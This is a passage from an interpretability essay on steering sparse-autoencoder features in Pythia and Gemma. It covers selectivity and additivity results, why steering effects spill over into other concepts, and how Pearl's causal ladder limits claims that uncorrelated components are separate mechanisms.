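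The table gives the average of each score, with the best single feature or concept in brackets.

| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
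| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering did raise the intended concept, but it usually shifted several others as well, even when the training concepts were almost uncorrelated.

The scores look worse than they are because each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values. A feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average unintended effect is 38% to 49% of the intended one, and at 0.84 it is 13% to 17%. The Top-K features in Pythia were therefore fairly selective on average, while the ReLU features were not. Still, features that track one concept almost exclusively ought to score higher than this.

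### Disjoint effects

The features might interfere with each other, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this separately. They call two features *disjoint* if they act on non-overlapping subspaces without interacting. To test for this, they steered each feature alone, added the two effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once.

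Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both together raises them by 2.5 and 4, the features pass the test, although neither is selective.

The real features came very close to this. Across five steering strengths, the sums predicted the combined effects with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to change one mechanism and observe the output to establish that two mechanisms are independent, because showing that their subspaces do not interact is not enough.

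That conclusion is right, but the test doesn't show that the subspaces are separate. If the later layers respond linearly, the effects of any two directions add up, even if the directions are identical. A high R² shows that the layers between the steering and the probe responded almost linearly to these changes.

The result for SSAEs may have been guaranteed in advance. They were trained on the last layer, because their theory applies there, while the other SAEs were trained on a middle layer. If the SSAEs were also steered at the last layer, there was no other layer between the change and the linear probe, so the effects had to be additive.

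### Why the effects spill over

Features may affect several concepts additively because later layers read those concepts along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose two features have uncorrelated scores and the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers read sentiment along (1, 0) and science along (0.6, 0.8). Pushing the first feature by one unit raises sentiment by 1 and science by 0.6. Pushing both by one unit raises sentiment by 1 and science by 1.4, the sum of their separate effects. The first feature therefore changes science as well as sentiment, even though the two features are uncorrelated and perpendicular and their effects add.

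Principal components could be in this position. Selective control is possible here because moving along (1, −0.75) raises sentiment by 1 and leaves science unchanged. But the covariance matrix gives no way to find that direction.

Overlap between the features' own directions can cause the same problem. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) models an activation as DZ, where the columns of D are feature directions and Z holds the features' values. It argues that features with similar directions are harder to change in isolation, and gives a numerical example in which interference moves an intervention's outcome away from the intended one. If later layers read each feature along its own direction, moving the activation one unit along one feature's direction changes the reading of another by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Joshi and colleagues report in their position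 paper on causal claims that training with a penalty on such overlap reduced the interference. Mueller and colleagues did not report the angles between their steered directions, so their data don't show whether overlap was a cause.

The SSAE results give some support to this kind of explanation. Selectivity was only 0.29 to 0.50. If the researchers did steer at the last layer, no later layer could have recombined the concepts, so the overlap must lie between the steering directions and the directions the probes read.

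The evidence for other explanations is mixed:

- **Correlated training sentences.** These are unlikely to be the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in two.
- **The wrong features.** Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that features which detect a concept in the input are seldom the ones that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with features chosen by gradients, for their influence on the last-layer probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. Choosing features for a *lack* of unintended effects might work better, and they did not try that.
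- **Faulty probes.** On unsteered sentences, the probes detected their own concepts accurately and did no better than chance on unrelated ones, which is reassuring. But five times a feature's highest value may push activations far from anything the probes saw in training, and the probes could then report changes that would never appear in the text.
- **Associations in the language model.** In web text, scientific writing may use the passive more often, so a model might reasonably treat "more scientific" as "more passive". The experiment varied only the data for the SAEs and probes, and not the text the language models had learned from. However, the chance-level accuracy of the voice probe on domains suggests that a real change of domain does not systematically change the model's reading of voice.

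Steering changed the text the models generated as well as the probe results. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils. With the science feature raised, the story was about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the SAE was trained on fully correlated sentences, the story also described the girl as brave, which fits the reported tendency of such features to change several concepts at once. These few examples can't show how often this happens.

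The sentences are also much simpler than ordinary text, and all four concepts are categories. Mueller and colleagues present the study as a way to learn when and why steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often it fails.

### From "uncorrelated" to "separate mechanisms"

The claim "these components are uncorrelated, so they are separate mechanisms" requires at least interventional evidence, because "separate mechanisms" implies something about what would happen if someone changed a component. Joshi and colleagues list PCA among the methods that give associational evidence, the lowest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, however causally a researcher interprets its output. The table applies the ladder's three rungs to the claim.

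| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation: the covariance of two scores is zero on a dataset | The scores have no linear relation on these inputs | Whether the network uses either component |
| Intervention: changing each score shifts its own output and leaves the other's alone | The components give separate control on the tested prompts | Whether other components do the same job, and whether the result holds on other text |
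| Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, a different score would have changed the answer | The score made a difference to this answer | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

The sentence has a second problem, which Joshi and colleagues call an identification gap. Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations equally well. For example, swapping a whole subspace between two prompts, as in the causal-variable benchmark, cannot justify naming one axis "sentiment" and another "tense". To name the axes individually, a researcher needs either an assumption that singles them out, such as the conditions of the PCA or ICA theorem, or separate interventions on each axis.

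Successful steering doesn't prove that a component is the variable the model normally uses. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering direction as a control handle, which may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. They would want to see the direction work on other kinds of text, affect only its own concept, and combine predictably with other interventions. The features in the steering experiment mostly combined predictably, but they also affected other concepts.

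Evidence that a component is sufficient to change an output does not show that it is necessary. Conversely, when a concept has about ten features, removing one may change little even if the network uses that feature, as with the neurons that shared a fur signal.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate counterfactual claims with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have answered if one layer's activation had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. In their account, answering this takes three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the original run, change the activation, and recompute the output with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary activation swaps perform only the second step.

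This seems too strict for a claim about a single activation. A neural network without random sampling has no hidden factors once the prompt and weights are fixed, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed gives the counterfactual answer directly. The difficulty is real for claims about concepts, because there are many ways to make an activation "less about Paris" and they may lead to different answers.

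A defensible version of the original sentence would report both kinds of evidence and their limits. A researcher might write that two scores had zero covariance on 1,000 sentences, and that nobody has tested other kinds of text. The researcher might add that raising the first score changed the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and those of every other tested concept by less than 0.1, and that raising the second did the same for past tense. Joshi and colleagues propose a checklist that covers much the same information: the exact quantity measured, the rung of the evidence, the rung of the claim, the alternatives still open, the robustness checks and the scope.

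Interpretability papers often seem to make claims stronger than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5% of those they could score used wording that could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. In 12.4%, the gap was two levels of evidence, typically because a paper used purely observational evidence to say that a model "encodes" or "represents" something.

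These figures are rough. The researchers did not choose the papers at random, and they counted hedged claims, such as "may encode", as unhedged. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original judgements under human supervision. When seven models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share of claims they judged to have a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%.
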